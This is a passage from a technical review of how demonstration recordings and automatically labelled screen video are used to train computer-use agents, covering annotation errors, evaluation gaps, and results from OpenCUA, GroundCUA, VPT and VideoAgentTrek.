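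Cleaning the data raised scores less than the error rate might suggest. On the harder tasks, the score of Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the three agents, rose from 61.2% to 76.5%, but 10.5 points of that increase came from a new scoring rule that accepts a tap anywhere on the correct button. Correcting the tasks added only 4.8 points, and that gain is somewhat biased upward because Leung and colleagues looked for faults only in tasks the agents had failed.

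Other projects discard much more than 30% of their data, but their discard rates aren't error rates. *SpiritSight Agent* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to judge whether each step in part of Android in the Wild was reasonable. Of 1.48 million samples, 0.63 million were kept. Two annotators checked 100 of the kept steps and found 93.7% sound. The paper leaves making the rejections more accurate to future work, so some of the discarded steps were presumably fine.

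Yang and colleagues filtered seven web and phone datasets from 170,000 steps to 81,000. They had a model predict each action ten times and dropped the step if fewer than three predictions matched the recording. They also dropped steps whose recorded position fell outside the element the person apparently meant to click. The prediction test catches bad labels, but it also removes correct but difficult steps, which may be the ones a model most needs to learn.

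Grounding labels also contain errors. *UIPro* (2025) reports that 29.0% of the interface-element data from one source was noise, such as blank or invisible elements.

Published error rates for desktop demonstrations are harder to find, and the phone figures don't transfer directly because task lengths differ. Phone tasks in AndroidControl average 5.5 steps, while desktop tasks in AgentNet average 18.6. If 2% of steps were wrong, independently of one another, about one in ten AndroidControl tasks would contain an error, compared with almost a third of AgentNet tasks.

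### Faulty steps and mismatched instructions

*GUI-Robust* (2025) lists wrong coordinates, ambiguous descriptions and wrong actions as common problems when people record and label everything by hand. An early mistake can affect the whole recording, as when an annotator misreads the goal and then competently performs the wrong task. Emphasising these problems helps the paper's case for a semi-automated alternative, but the audits of AndroidControl found similar ones.

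Needless steps are less obvious because nothing visibly fails. Someone who wants to change a date format might open the Insert menu, close it and then open the Format menu. A model trained on all three clicks may learn to open Insert first.

A mismatch between the instruction and the recording is sometimes easy to fix. If the instruction asks for a table with five rows and the annotator made one with four, a developer can change the instruction to ask for four. The recording is then a correct demonstration of a slightly different task.

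Developers can also repair some faults in the screenshots. If a screenshot reveals the coming click, *UI-Mate* replaces it with an earlier one, and if the screen hadn't finished loading, it uses a later one. It discards a recording only if the damage can't be repaired or if the annotation tool has contaminated the recording.

### Reasons that aren't on the screen

As Nayak and colleagues point out, a raw recording captures what someone did but not why. Suppose an accountant approves one invoice and leaves an almost identical one unpaid because a colleague phoned to say the second delivery arrived damaged. The recording doesn't include the call, so a model trained to predict her actions will rely on visible differences between the invoices. If only the unpaid one has a scanned attachment, the model may learn to hold back invoices with attachments.

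Researchers in imitation learning call this causal confusion. The standard example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on video of the road and the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, without learning to watch for pedestrians. It does well on the recordings but fails when it drives, because the light now comes on only after the model has braked. A pointer already resting on the correct button is the same kind of false cue.

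More recordings solve only part of the problem. If the accountant approves other invoices with attachments, the model is less likely to rely on that rule. But the recordings still won't contain the phone call, so the model can learn at most how often she holds an invoice back. A good agent would ask someone about the delivery, and the recordings have no example of that.

People's memories and habits can mislead a model trained on their recordings. An employee may save every report in a folder called "Q2 final" because her team agreed to months ago. If most of the recordings come from that team, the model may try to use the folder on other people's computers.

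Recordings of staged tasks have a different gap, because the annotator may already know what to do. Wang and colleagues gave AgentNet's annotators relevant YouTube tutorials to help them think of new tasks. Someone who has just watched a tutorial on pivot tables can go straight to the right menu. The recording then shows an efficient way to make the table, but not how someone who had forgotten where the command was would find it.

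### What narration can add

Developers usually have a model write the missing reasons for a person's actions afterwards. Nayak and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write an average of 497 words per step. At about 12 steps per task, that is roughly 6,000 words to explain about 20 seconds of work. The model has only the recording to work from, so it could not include reasons that were never recorded, such as an accountant's phone call.

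The model that writes the reasons is also given the person's next action. Wang and colleagues mark each click in red and supply a close-up. This helps the model describe the right button, but also makes it more likely to justify whatever the person did, including mistakes. Yang and colleagues therefore let their model choose a different action if it has a good reason, and then filter out mismatches. *UI-Mate* rejects explanations that reveal information the agent wouldn't have when it acts.

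Spoken narration, which Mercor asks for in its listings, can add information from outside the screen. For example, the accountant could say, "I'm leaving this one because the delivery was damaged." However, much of what people say may repeat what the log already shows, such as "now I'm opening the invoice". A staged task may also involve no phone call or office agreement to mention. Narration can therefore add the most to recordings of ordinary work, but talking aloud all day would also be most disruptive there.

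Laboratories are willing to pay for narration, which suggests that they expect it to help, but this doesn't show how much it helps. It would be useful to train two copies of the same model on the same recordings, one with the spoken reasons and the other with reasons written by a different model. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the benefit of narration is plausible but mostly untested.

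### Redaction and changing software

Removing private information can create gaps. For example, a person might read a customer's name in an email and then select that customer from the fourth row of a list. If the developer blacks out the name in both places, the recording no longer shows why the person chose that row, and a model trained on it may learn to choose the fourth row regardless of the name. Using the same invented name in both places would preserve the connection.

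AgentNet avoids such broken steps because its reviewers reject the whole task. Wang and colleagues also use GPT-4o to rate how sensitive each task is, but it sometimes gives the highest rating to a recording in which a password field appears and nobody types in it. Human reviewers usually recognise these false alarms. A developer who relied on the automatic rating alone would probably lose many harmless recordings that include a login page.

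Recordings can also become outdated. If a software update moves the Export button from the toolbar into the File menu, an old recording is still correct for the old version but misleading for the new one. Changes in procedure do more harm than changes in position alone. The model learns from screenshots, so it can often recognise a button that has moved, but if the new version requires approval before export, the old recordings don't show how to request it.

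*UI-Mate* addresses outdated recordings in a system that gives the agent a demonstration to consult while it works. The system converts each recording into written subtasks and descriptions of what to look for, without pixel positions. Its training includes demonstrations that don't match the current screen, so that the agent learns to rely on the screen instead. This reduces the harm, but the agent still has to work out the new procedure itself.

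### Several acceptable actions

Alternative ways of doing a task cause problems in testing as well as in training. If an annotator reopened a closed browser tab through the history menu, a test that accepts only the recorded action will fail an agent that presses Ctrl+Shift+T, even though the shortcut is quicker.

Yang and colleagues analyse how far a test of this kind can predict success on live tasks. Under certain assumptions, they show that

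$$J \geq 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta)$$

Here *J* is the probability that the agent completes a live task, and *H* is the maximum number of steps. *M* is the average probability that the agent chooses the recorded action, and η is the average probability that it chooses a valid action that the recording doesn't contain. *C* measures how much more often the agent reaches particular screens than the demonstrators did.

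Suppose a task has ten steps, *C* is 1 and the agent matches the recording 90% of the time. If all the other actions are mistakes, the formula's lower bound on the agent's success rate is zero. If half of them are valid alternatives, the bound is 50%. A test that stores one answer per step gives both agents the same score. The formula also holds only if the agent never reaches a screen that is missing from the demonstrations, which is unlikely in practice.

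*MobiBench* (2025) directly measured this effect on a phone agent. Scoring the agent against a single recorded path understated its success rate by 16.09 percentage points, or about half. Storing several acceptable actions per step closed most of the gap. *UItron* (2025) reports that the same model consistently scored higher in live tests than against recorded answers. It attributes this to the freedom to explore and recover from errors, so alternative actions may explain only part of the difference.

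Another solution is to record several people doing the same task. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents that assist older adults, merges such recordings into a graph. Each screen is a point, and each action is an arrow to the next screen. An agent succeeds if its actions lead to the final screen, even if it starts on one person's route and finishes on another's. An agent still can't get credit for a valid route that none of the recorded people took.

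Click positions raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Nayak and colleagues note that a click 30 pixels from the recorded one may hit the right button, while a click 10 pixels away may hit the button beside it. In their test, a 50-pixel limit accepted 37.7% of the larger model's positions, while the human check accepted 52.4%. The human check covered fewer tasks, so the difference only roughly indicates how much the distance rule understates accuracy.

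### How well AgentNetBench predicts live results

Wang and colleagues kept 100 AgentNet tasks out of training to make an offline test, AgentNetBench. They reviewed each task by hand, clarified the goal, removed redundant actions and added acceptable alternatives. A click counts as correct if it lands inside a box around the target. Typed text can differ slightly from what is expected, but a keyboard shortcut must match exactly, and the agent must end the task at the right step.

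The table compares the results with live scores on OSWorld-Verified:

| Model | AgentNetBench, correct steps | OSWorld-Verified, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenAI's computer-use model | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |

The offline and live rankings agree except that OpenCUA-7B and OpenAI's model swap places. OpenCUA-7B had an advantage offline because Wang and colleagues had trained it on similar tasks with the same set of actions. OpenAI's model was much better at ending tasks at the right moment (80.0% correct, compared with 44.3% for OpenCUA-7B). Random variation could also explain the reversal, since OpenCUA-7B scored 26.2% in one of its three live runs.

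AgentNetBench is less informative about how much models differ. OpenAI's model led Qwen2.5-VL-72B by only six points offline but completed almost six times as many live tasks. Small differences in accuracy per step compound over a task. If a task needed 15 correct actions in a row, a model with 73.1% accuracy per step would succeed about 3.7 times as often as one with 67.0%.

AgentNetBench is therefore a quick, inexpensive way to compare models that differ considerably in ability, but it is less reliable for models that are close. Every model in the table completed fewer than a third of the live tasks, so the results don't show whether the ranking would hold for today's leading agents, which complete about 86%. The test also can't measure recovery from mistakes well, because a wrong action doesn't change the next screenshot.

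### Whether to keep mistakes

Earlier projects asked annotators for flawless demonstrations, which makes sense because behaviour cloning trains a model to copy whatever the person did, including errors. *WebSTAR* (2025) supports this with evidence from agents' runs. Fewer than half the steps in its successful runs were correct, and training on only the correct steps worked better than training on all of them, even with about half as much data.

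Wang and colleagues keep mistakes in their data so that agents can learn to recover from their own. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) reports that the success rate of the agent GUI-Owl-7B fell from 28.7% to 10.4% when it had to continue after earlier errors.

A developer can reconcile the two positions by showing the model a mistake without training it to make one. Suppose an annotator inserts a table with two rows and five columns, presses Ctrl+Z and then inserts one with five rows and two columns. The developer can leave the first insertion in the history and train the model only on the undo and the correct insertion. Wang and colleagues do something similar by skipping the steps that their automatic checker flags.

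*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) applies the same idea to agents' runs. If an agent repeats an action several times without making progress, the repetitions remain in the history, but the model isn't trained to imitate them. It can then learn what to do after getting stuck.

There is a good case for keeping mistakes that the annotator noticed and corrected. An uncorrected mistake doesn't show an agent how to recover, and it can do harm if the checker misses it. Human mistakes also differ from those of agents. A person who clicks a button and sees nothing happen will usually try something else, whereas Wang and colleagues' agents sometimes repeated the same click indefinitely. Even a large collection of human corrections may therefore contain few examples of escaping from that kind of loop.

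## Training experiments with annotated demonstrations

The OpenCUA project of 2025 is the most detailed public test of what a model can learn from recordings. Wang and colleagues first took a model that could already read text and images and fine-tuned (further trained) it on about 27,000 trajectories of screenshots and actions without explanations. The resulting agent completed 4.4% of the 369 tasks in the original OSWorld. An agent trained with their full method on about the same number of trajectories completed 18.5%.

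The two runs are probably comparable, since Wang and colleagues plot them in the same figure. But they name the base model, Alibaba's open model Qwen2-VL, only for the higher score. The full recipe adds written reasoning, screenshots from earlier steps, a preliminary round of grounding practice and ordinary text unrelated to computer use, so the 14-point difference is the combined effect of these changes.

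### How a model writes the missing reasons

The largest addition is text that the annotators never wrote. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, produces it in three roles.

As the reflector, Claude compares the screenshots before and after each action and judges whether the step was correct and necessary. If it was not, Claude explains the fault, and training skips that step. If it was, Claude describes what changed on the screen. As the generator, Claude writes the reasoning for each step, using the task, the screenshots, the earlier actions, the reflector's notes and the action the person took. The reflector also checks this reasoning, for example whether the action it describes matches the recorded command. As the summarizer, Claude rewrites vague instructions to match what the person did and scores each trajectory for efficiency, difficulty and how well it fits the goal.

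Because the generator has the reflector's notes, the reasoning for the step after a skipped mistake can begin by noticing what went wrong.

The generator's text has three levels of detail. In one AgentNet task, the annotator has to look up the first word of a document's second paragraph on Wikipedia and add the description as a footnote. The word is "Travelers". By step 5, the annotator has copied it and switched to a browser tab that still shows an old search for "gpt". The three levels for that step, in shortened form, are:

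| Level | What it adds | Text for this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The action | Click the search box that contains "gpt": `click(x=0.157, y=0.1229)` |
| 2 | A thought before the action | The word is on the clipboard, but the box still contains the old search. I need to replace it, find the article and return to the document. |
| 3 | An observation before the thought | This is a page of Google results for "gpt", with several tabs open and a list of related questions. |

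The full thought is about 300 words for one click. It describes the click as "the most efficient next action", although going directly to Wikipedia appears just before as an alternative. Claude seems to have defended the annotator's choice without really comparing the options.

The reasoning changes what the model learns to predict. Let *c*ₜ be everything the model receives at step *t*: the instruction, the recent screenshots and short descriptions of the earlier actions. Let *r*ₜ be the reasoning and *a*ₜ the action. For each step, training now tries to increase

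$$\log \pi(r_t \mid c_t) + \log \pi(a_t \mid c_t, r_t)$$

The first term is the log-probability that the model assigns to the reasoning, and the second is the log-probability of the action given that reasoning. Behaviour cloning on bare pairs has only an action term, so the model has to predict the coordinates directly from the screenshot. With reasoning, it can first work out that the search box contains the wrong word. However, most of what it learns to write no longer comes from a person. In the Wikipedia example, the annotator supplied one short command and Claude wrote everything else.

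Wang and colleagues spent about $20,000 on annotation, or roughly 90 cents per task, and only about 60 cents per task on the reasoning Claude wrote. At ten tasks an hour, the annotation cost comes to about $9 an hour, less than a tenth of the $100 an hour that Mercor offers office experts.

### Which parts of the recipe helped

Wang and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a recipe to see how much it matters. These are their results on OSWorld, with the first comparison repeated for scale:

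| What changed | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole recipe | Bare pairs: 4.4% | Full recipe: 18.5% |
| Levels used in training | Level 2 only: 13.1% | All three levels: 18.5% |
| Type of reasoning | Short: 11.5% | Long, with reflection: 15.3% |
| Level the agent writes during the test | Level 1: 16.9%; level 3: 17.6% | Level 2: 18.5% |

The comparison of short and long reasoning used only 17,000 trajectories, 3,000 of them from Ubuntu, the operating system that OSWorld uses. Even so, the model trained with short reasoning scored more than twice as high as the one trained on 27,000 trajectories without reasoning. This suggests that including some reasoning matters more than making it elaborate, although other parts of the training recipe may account for some of the difference.

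Training on all three levels raised the agent's score by 5.4 points, even though it used only one level in the test. Wang and colleagues argue that each level teaches a different connection. Level 1 links a short description directly to a command, while level 3 gives the model practice at reading the screen.

More surprisingly, an agent that went almost straight to the action (last row) did nearly as well as one that wrote out its thoughts first. The reasoning may therefore have helped mainly during training, by showing the model what to pay attention to. Level 3 scored slightly lower than level 2, and Wang and colleagues found that its descriptions often included irrelevant elements that could mislead the agent. The list of related questions about "gpt" is an example.

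The differences in the last row are too small to rely on. Three runs of the finished 7-billion-parameter model, OpenCUA-7B, under the same conditions ranged from 23.1% to 26.2%. Details as minor as the system date changed the outcome of some tasks. The 1.6-point gap could easily be chance, and the 3.8-point difference for reflection is only slightly larger than the spread between those runs.

Wang and colleagues suspect that reflection helps agents correct their own errors. In one test run, the agent had to install a Chrome extension from a folder on the desktop. It opened the right settings page, but overlooked the "Developer mode" switch and followed a link to Chrome's online store. When a sign-in prompt appeared, the agent reasoned that a local file shouldn't require an account. It then went back, found the switch and finished at step 15. The researchers chose this example from the successful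 runs, however, and their error study found that agents still often failed to notice mistakes or had no reliable way to undo them.

Adding general text to the training data slightly improved the agent, even though the text had nothing to do with computers. Giving the agent its full earlier thoughts as history, instead of short action descriptions, did not improve performance and may have carried old errors forward.

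### More recordings, and other operating systems

With the full recipe, agents trained on more recordings scored higher. Qwen2-VL scored 9.8% on OSWorld after training on 7,000 Ubuntu trajectories, and 18.5% after training on 10,000 Ubuntu trajectories and 17,000 from Windows and macOS.

Wang and colleagues also varied each source separately and measured the average improvement across three tests: OSWorld, AgentNetBench and WindowsAgentArena (154 live tasks on Windows). Results improved by 72% when Ubuntu trajectories increased from 3,000 to 10,000, and by 125% when Windows and macOS trajectories increased from 3,000 to 14,000. These are relative gains, so a rise from 4% to 9% would count as 125%.

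The three comparisons follow a similar pattern. If the score grows in proportion to the amount of data raised to some power α, then α is the logarithm of the increase in score divided by the logarithm of the increase in data:

| Recordings | Increase in data | Increase in score | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 3.3 times | 1.72 times | 0.45 |
| Windows and macOS | 4.7 times | 2.25 times | 0.53 |
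| Combined | 3.9 times | 1.89 times | 0.47 |

An α of 0.5 means that doubling the score takes four times as much data. If that trend held, raising this small model's score from 18.5% to 86%, about the level of today's leading agents, would take roughly 580,000 trajectories. These would cost about $800,000 at OpenCUA's rates, which a large developer could easily afford. But the trend is calculated from the first and last points of each comparison, and growth has to slow as scores approach 100%. Each added recording also came with more of Claude's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much the recordings would have helped without it.

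Models trained only on Ubuntu recordings improved on WindowsAgentArena, and models trained only on Windows and macOS recordings improved on OSWorld. Recordings from the matching system still worked better. This advantage was smaller on WindowsAgentArena than on OSWorld, perhaps because the Windows test includes several of the same open-source programs, which work much the same way on either system.

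The OpenCUA project page overstates these results when it says they prove that skills transfer and that the models aren't memorising interface patterns. Any of the recordings could teach a model the command format and when to stop, which would raise its score everywhere. But a model probably learns the format from the first few thousand trajectories, so the continued improvement up to 14,000 suggests that it was also learning something more useful.

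### From 5% to 45%

Wang and colleagues then applied the method to larger models. These are the scores on OSWorld-Verified with a limit of 100 steps:

| Base model | Before | After | Trajectories used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 10.3% | 17.7% | About 28,000 from people |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.9% | 34.8% | About 41,000 from people |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.0% | 45.0% | More from people, plus 8,000 rollouts |

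The last row shows the project's best-known result, a ninefold improvement. The gains depended heavily on the base model. Kimi-VL-A3B started with the highest score and ended with the lowest, while a version of Qwen2-VL trained on the same recordings reached 23.1%. Kimi-VL-A3B activates only 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters at a time, and Wang and colleagues trained it for fewer steps.

The 45.0% can't be attributed to the recordings alone. The 72-billion-parameter model, OpenCUA-72B, was first trained on 250 billion tokens that included grounding examples, general text and general images. Wang and colleagues describe the training mixture for OpenCUA-7B in more detail. Trajectories and similar planning data made up only 20% of it, grounding data another 20%, and general material the remaining 60%.

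The 8,000 rollouts were only part of OpenCUA-72B's training data, but they may have mattered more than their number suggests, because the system that produced them did better on OSWorld-Verified than OpenCUA-72B did after training. That system paired OpenAI's o3 with the grounding model Jedi on Ubuntu, and Yutori reports that the pair completes 51.0% of the benchmark on its own.

OpenCUA-32B, the model in the middle row, is a clearer example because its training didn't include those rollouts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote the reasoning it was trained on, and Yutori lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 35.6% and OpenCUA-32B at 34.8%. So neither OpenCUA model outperformed the strongest AI system that had contributed to its training. The recordings may still have helped, since Claude's text explained actions that people had chosen, but it is hard to separate what the models learned from people from what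 they learned from other models. A useful control would be to have Claude annotate the same number of agent-made trajectories and train an identical model on those.

OpenCUA's agents still lacked some ordinary office knowledge. One failed a spreadsheet task because it didn't know the VLOOKUP function. Another filled blank cells one at a time because it didn't know how to fill them all at once. Some agents also kept going after finishing a task and spoiled the result. Raising the limit from 50 to 100 steps improved OpenCUA-32B's score by only 0.7 points, and most of the extra steps went unused or were wasted.

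The agents could often complete more tasks over several attempts than in one. OpenCUA-72B completed about 53% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. The Qwen2-VL version completed 18.4% on an average attempt with a 50-step limit, and 39.2% in at least one of 16. This is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt worked, but later training can reinforce the successful attempts.

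### Human labels for finding screen elements

OpenCUA also offers some evidence that demonstrations teach models more than where to click. On OSWorld-G, a grounding test based on Ubuntu screens, the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 46.5% and OpenCUA's version of Qwen2-VL scored 45.7%. But the unmodified model completed 3.9% of whole tasks, while OpenCUA's completed 23.1%. Since the two were about equally good at finding a named button, the advantage must have come from something else, such as choosing the right button.

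Feizi and colleagues studied grounding separately. They made 700,000 pairs of an instruction and a target from the labelled screenshots in GroundCUA, and used them to train GroundNext in two sizes, starting from Qwen2.5-VL. They then used another 10,000 examples for reinforcement learning. For each instruction, the model proposed eight positions and received a score for each, from 1 for a point near the centre of the correct element to −1 for a point far outside it. Training made the higher-scoring positions more likely. This differs from reinforcement learning on live tasks because the model was learning from boxes that people had drawn.

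The table gives averages over four grounding tests. The figures for Qwen2.5-VL use its agent mode, in which it scores higher.

| Model | Training examples | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, no further training | None | 52.3% | 56.6% |
| Jedi | 9 million | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GroundNext, before reinforcement learning | 700,000 | 68.4% | 71.8% |
| GroundNext, after reinforcement learning | 710,000 | 70.0% | 73.0% |

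GroundNext scored about 8 points higher than Jedi with less than a tenth as many examples. The gap is far larger on a fifth test, UI-Vision, which is not in the table. The 7-billion-parameter GroundNext scored 58.7% on it before reinforcement learning, compared with Jedi's 24.8%. UI-Vision comes from the same recording project as GroundCUA and covers mostly the same applications, so it is a weaker test of performance on unfamiliar software. Feizi and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and also report averages that exclude UI-Vision.

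They also ran a fairer comparison, training the same small model five times with identical settings, each time on 100,000 examples from a different dataset. GroundCUA gave clearly the best average score, even when the UI-Vision test was excluded. This is good evidence that its examples are more useful than the same number from the other datasets, at least for desktop software. It doesn't show that human labelling is the reason, because GroundCUA has crowded, high-resolution desktop screens like those in most of the tests, while some of the other datasets contain mainly web pages. To isolate the effect of human labels, a researcher would need to label the same screenshots automatically and train a second model on the result.

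The smaller GroundNext had better grounding than the larger Jedi, scoring 64.2% on OSWorld-G compared with 54.1%, but it didn't complete more tasks. With o3 planning the steps, GroundNext completed 50.6% of OSWorld-Verified and Jedi completed 51.0%, while o3 alone completed 23.0%. One explanation is that o3's planning became the main limit once a model could find most buttons.

### The 60% failure rate in professional programs

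In the abstract of *CUA-Suite*, Nayak and colleagues report a task failure rate of about 60% for current models in professional desktop applications. This is misleading because no model in the experiment attempted to complete a task.

They instead tested whether OpenCUA's models could predict a person's next action. Each model received the task instruction, the person's last five actions and the current screenshot. Under the 50-pixel rule, the 32-billion-parameter model got 37.7% of 1,999 positions right, and the remaining 62.3% is probably the source of the "60%". The 7-billion-parameter model got 16.5% right.

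Some of the misses were large. In Krita, the model aimed at the Layers panel on the far right of the screen when it needed a tool on the left. In FreeCAD, a 3D design program, it clicked a toolbar icon when it should have right-clicked an item in the list of parts.

In the human check, which didn't rely on the distance rule, 57.6% of the larger model's steps were correct overall. Besides missing its targets, the model had trouble with typing and keyboard shortcuts, which accounted for 66 of the 81 steps in which it chose the wrong action.

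Neither result measures the share of whole tasks that an agent would fail, which could be much higher than 60%. With about 12 steps per task and a 57.6% chance of getting each one right, an agent that needed every step to be correct would finish about one task in 750. A real agent could recover from some errors or take another valid route, but it would also have to continue from its own mistakes, whereas the test gave the model a correct history at every step. Accuracy also varied widely across the 49 tasks that the person checked, with the model getting more than 80% of the steps right in nine tasks and fewer than 30% right in seven.

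Nayak and colleagues present their recordings as a remedy for these weaknesses, and they may be right, but they didn't train a model on the recordings and test it again. They reused OpenCUA's reasoning pipeline with a newer Claude model, which shows that the annotation method works on other recordings but not that it produces a better agent.

### Stronger agents in 2026

Much smaller models soon caught up with OpenCUA-72B. Yutori lists EvoCUA, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan, at 46.1% in January 2026, and a larger version at 56.7%. OpenCUA's absolute scores are therefore out of date, but its comparisons between training methods are still informative.

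The newer scores don't confirm that recordings work, because the leaderboard doesn't list training data. Moonshot AI, for example, supplied many of OpenCUA's recordings, and its own models rose from 10.3% in July 2025 to 73.1% in April 2026. But the Kimi model that scored 73.1% differed from the earlier one in much more than its exposure to recordings.

The results for ScaleCUA, which combines human and automatic data, are easier to interpret. Liu and colleagues report that it beat the baselines by 26.6 points on a test of web tasks and by 10.7 points on ScreenSpot-Pro. On OSWorld-G, ScaleCUA scored 60.6%, below the 67.2% that the larger GroundNext model reached before reinforcement learning, even though ScaleCUA's dataset has about 24 times as many grounding examples. The models and training methods differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Feizi and colleagues' finding that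 training on a smaller set of carefully labelled screens can give better results than training on a much larger one.

None of these results repeats OpenCUA's central comparison between bare and annotated recordings, but other researchers could come close. The public release contains nearly all the Windows and macOS recordings and the written reasoning, which they could remove for one of the two training runs. It has only about half of the 10,000 Ubuntu recordings in the original experiment, so the scores wouldn't match exactly. Training on each version several times, starting from a base model with a known score, would show how much a model learns from the recordings alone.

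## Large experiments with automatically labelled screen video

OpenCUA's developers needed a person to record every demonstration. YouTube already holds far more screen video than any developer could commission, but the videos come without a log of clicks and keystrokes. Several research groups and a startup have therefore trained models to infer those actions from the video.

### Labelling video that has no input log

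The developer first records a modest number of sessions with full input logs and uses them to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers a person's action from the screen before and after it. This model then labels the actions in video that has no input log. Finally, the developer trains an agent on the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

The labeller and the agent predict the same action from different information. Let *s*₁ to *s*_T be the frames of a video and *a*ₜ the action at time *t*. Leaving out the instruction and the earlier actions, the two predictions are:

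$$\text{Agent: } \pi(a_t \mid s_1, \ldots, s_t) \qquad\qquad \text{Labeller: } q(a_t \mid s_1, \ldots, s_t, \ldots, s_T)$$

An agent at work has only the frames up to the present. The labeller processes a finished video, so it can also use what happened next. This invented example shows why that helps:

| Time | What the video shows | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | An invoice number highlighted in an email | Pressed Cmd+C |
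| 2 seconds | A payment form with an empty box | Clicked the box |
| 4 seconds | The whole invoice number appears in the box at once | Pressed Cmd+V |

Copying changes nothing on the screen, so the frames just before and after Cmd+C are identical. But at 4 seconds the whole number appears at once, rather than one character at a time as it would if typed, so the person must have pasted it and therefore copied it earlier. The agent has a harder problem at 0 seconds, because it has to work out from the task that copying the number would be useful.

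Later frames don't always show what the person did. If the person had copied the number and never pasted it, the video would contain no trace of the shortcut. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also points out that several actions can produce similar outcomes. Pressing Enter and clicking OK look almost the same if the pointer is already on the button.

The agent's training objective is the same as before, except that the labeller's predicted action replaces the logged one. The agent therefore learns the labeller's mistakes as well as the person's.

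### Video PreTraining in Minecraft

OpenAI first used this method on a large scale in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) describe a labeller trained on 1,962 hours of play by contractors, with every key press and mouse movement logged. They found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and kept about 70,000, discarding footage that came from other versions of the game or had overlays such as the player's face.

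On contractor recordings kept out of training, the labeller got 90.6% of key presses right and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement. It was about a hundred times more data-efficient than a model that predicted the same actions without later frames. Baker and colleagues also trained labellers on smaller amounts of play. The resulting agents improved as the labeller's training data increased to about 100 hours of logged play, with little or no gain beyond that. The researchers put the cost of the contractor data they needed at about $2,000.

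The agent trained on the 70,000 hours learned to chop down trees, swim and hunt, but it made an average of only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Further training on labelled videos of the early game improved its existing skills without adding new ones. When Baker and colleagues instead continued training with recordings of contractors building a house, the agent began making wooden and stone tools. The logged recordings were therefore still useful after the videos had been labelled, at least when the recordings focused on a particular task.

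Reinforcement learning greatly improved the agent, which had already trained on labelled video and then on the early-game videos. It learned to make a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for people. An agent that began reinforcement learning without any video training earned almost no reward.

Minecraft video is easier to label than office work in one important respect, because the labeller has to learn the rules of only one program. The Minecraft agent also couldn't take instructions, though early experiments with video captions made it weakly steerable. To go beyond a single program, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) present a labeller for many desktop games in *D2E*. They used 259 hours of human play and more than 1,000 hours of automatically labelled play, and report that the labeller also worked well on unfamiliar games. Because games lack office features such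 as invoices and dropdown menus, these results are only indirect evidence about office software.

### VideoAgentTrek and software tutorials

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, applied the idea to ordinary software. They collected about 55,000 YouTube videos, or 10,000 hours, and used a cursor detector to select the parts where someone was operating a computer. This left 7,377 hours. They processed 39,000 of the videos into 1.52 million steps, or about 26 billion tokens of training data.

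Their labeller has two parts, both trained on OpenCUA's recordings. The first finds the start and end of each action, and the second fills in details such as the click position or the typed text. The detector learned from 154 hours of logged video. Lu and colleagues tested it on another 23 hours with logs, and had people judge 500 of the second model's answers on YouTube tutorials:

| Action | Share of real actions found | Details judged correct |
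|---|---|---|
| Scrolling | 80% | 74% |
| Clicking | 76% | 71% |
| Typing text | 64% | 67% |
| Dragging | 52% | 37% |
| Pressing a key | 8% | 36% |
| All actions | 70% | 66% |

When the detector reported an action, it was right 88% of the time. But if the 500 answers are typical, about a third of the 1.52 million steps contain a wrong detail. The labeller did worst on individual key presses, which often leave little visible evidence. Saving a file with a shortcut, for example, may change only a small icon, whereas a click usually makes a button react.

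Despite these errors, training on the labelled video improved performance. Lu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on the video and then on about 8 billion tokens of human demonstrations. The agent completed 14.1% of OSWorld-Verified tasks with a limit of 20 steps, compared with 9.3% for an agent trained only on the demonstrations. Each figure averages three runs, and every run with video training scored higher than every run without it, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. With a limit of 50 steps, the scores were 15.8% and 9.3%, from one run each.

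The 4.8-point gain can't be attributed to the labelled video alone. The training stage that used the video also included some examples of finding screen elements, and GPT-5 had written the reasoning for each step with the help of the presenter's narration.

Training on half of the video raised the 50-step score by 4.0 points, and adding the other half raised it by about another 2.5. On AgentNetBench, the offline test, the share of correct steps rose from 64.1% to 69.3%, but the agent's accuracy at ending tasks at the right moment fell from 58.8% to 23.7%. Tutorials often move straight on to the next feature, so they may give the agent little practice at recognising when a task is finished.

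Even with the video, the agent remained well behind OpenCUA-7B, an agent of about the same size, which completed 24.3% of tasks with only 15 steps. The two training recipes differ in too many ways to compare the two kinds of recording hour for hour. But 26 billion tokens of labelled tutorials weren't enough to make up for a weaker recipe.

### How much label accuracy matters

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Watch and Learn*, tested the effect of label quality more directly. They labelled the same 53,125 YouTube videos once with their own inverse dynamics model and once with TongUI, an earlier method that uses an existing agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, to identify the actions. They then trained agents on each version.

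| Agent and test | No video | TongUI labels | Song and colleagues' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OSWorld-Verified | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld-Verified | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, WindowsAgentArena | 18.1% | 12.9% | 24.0% |

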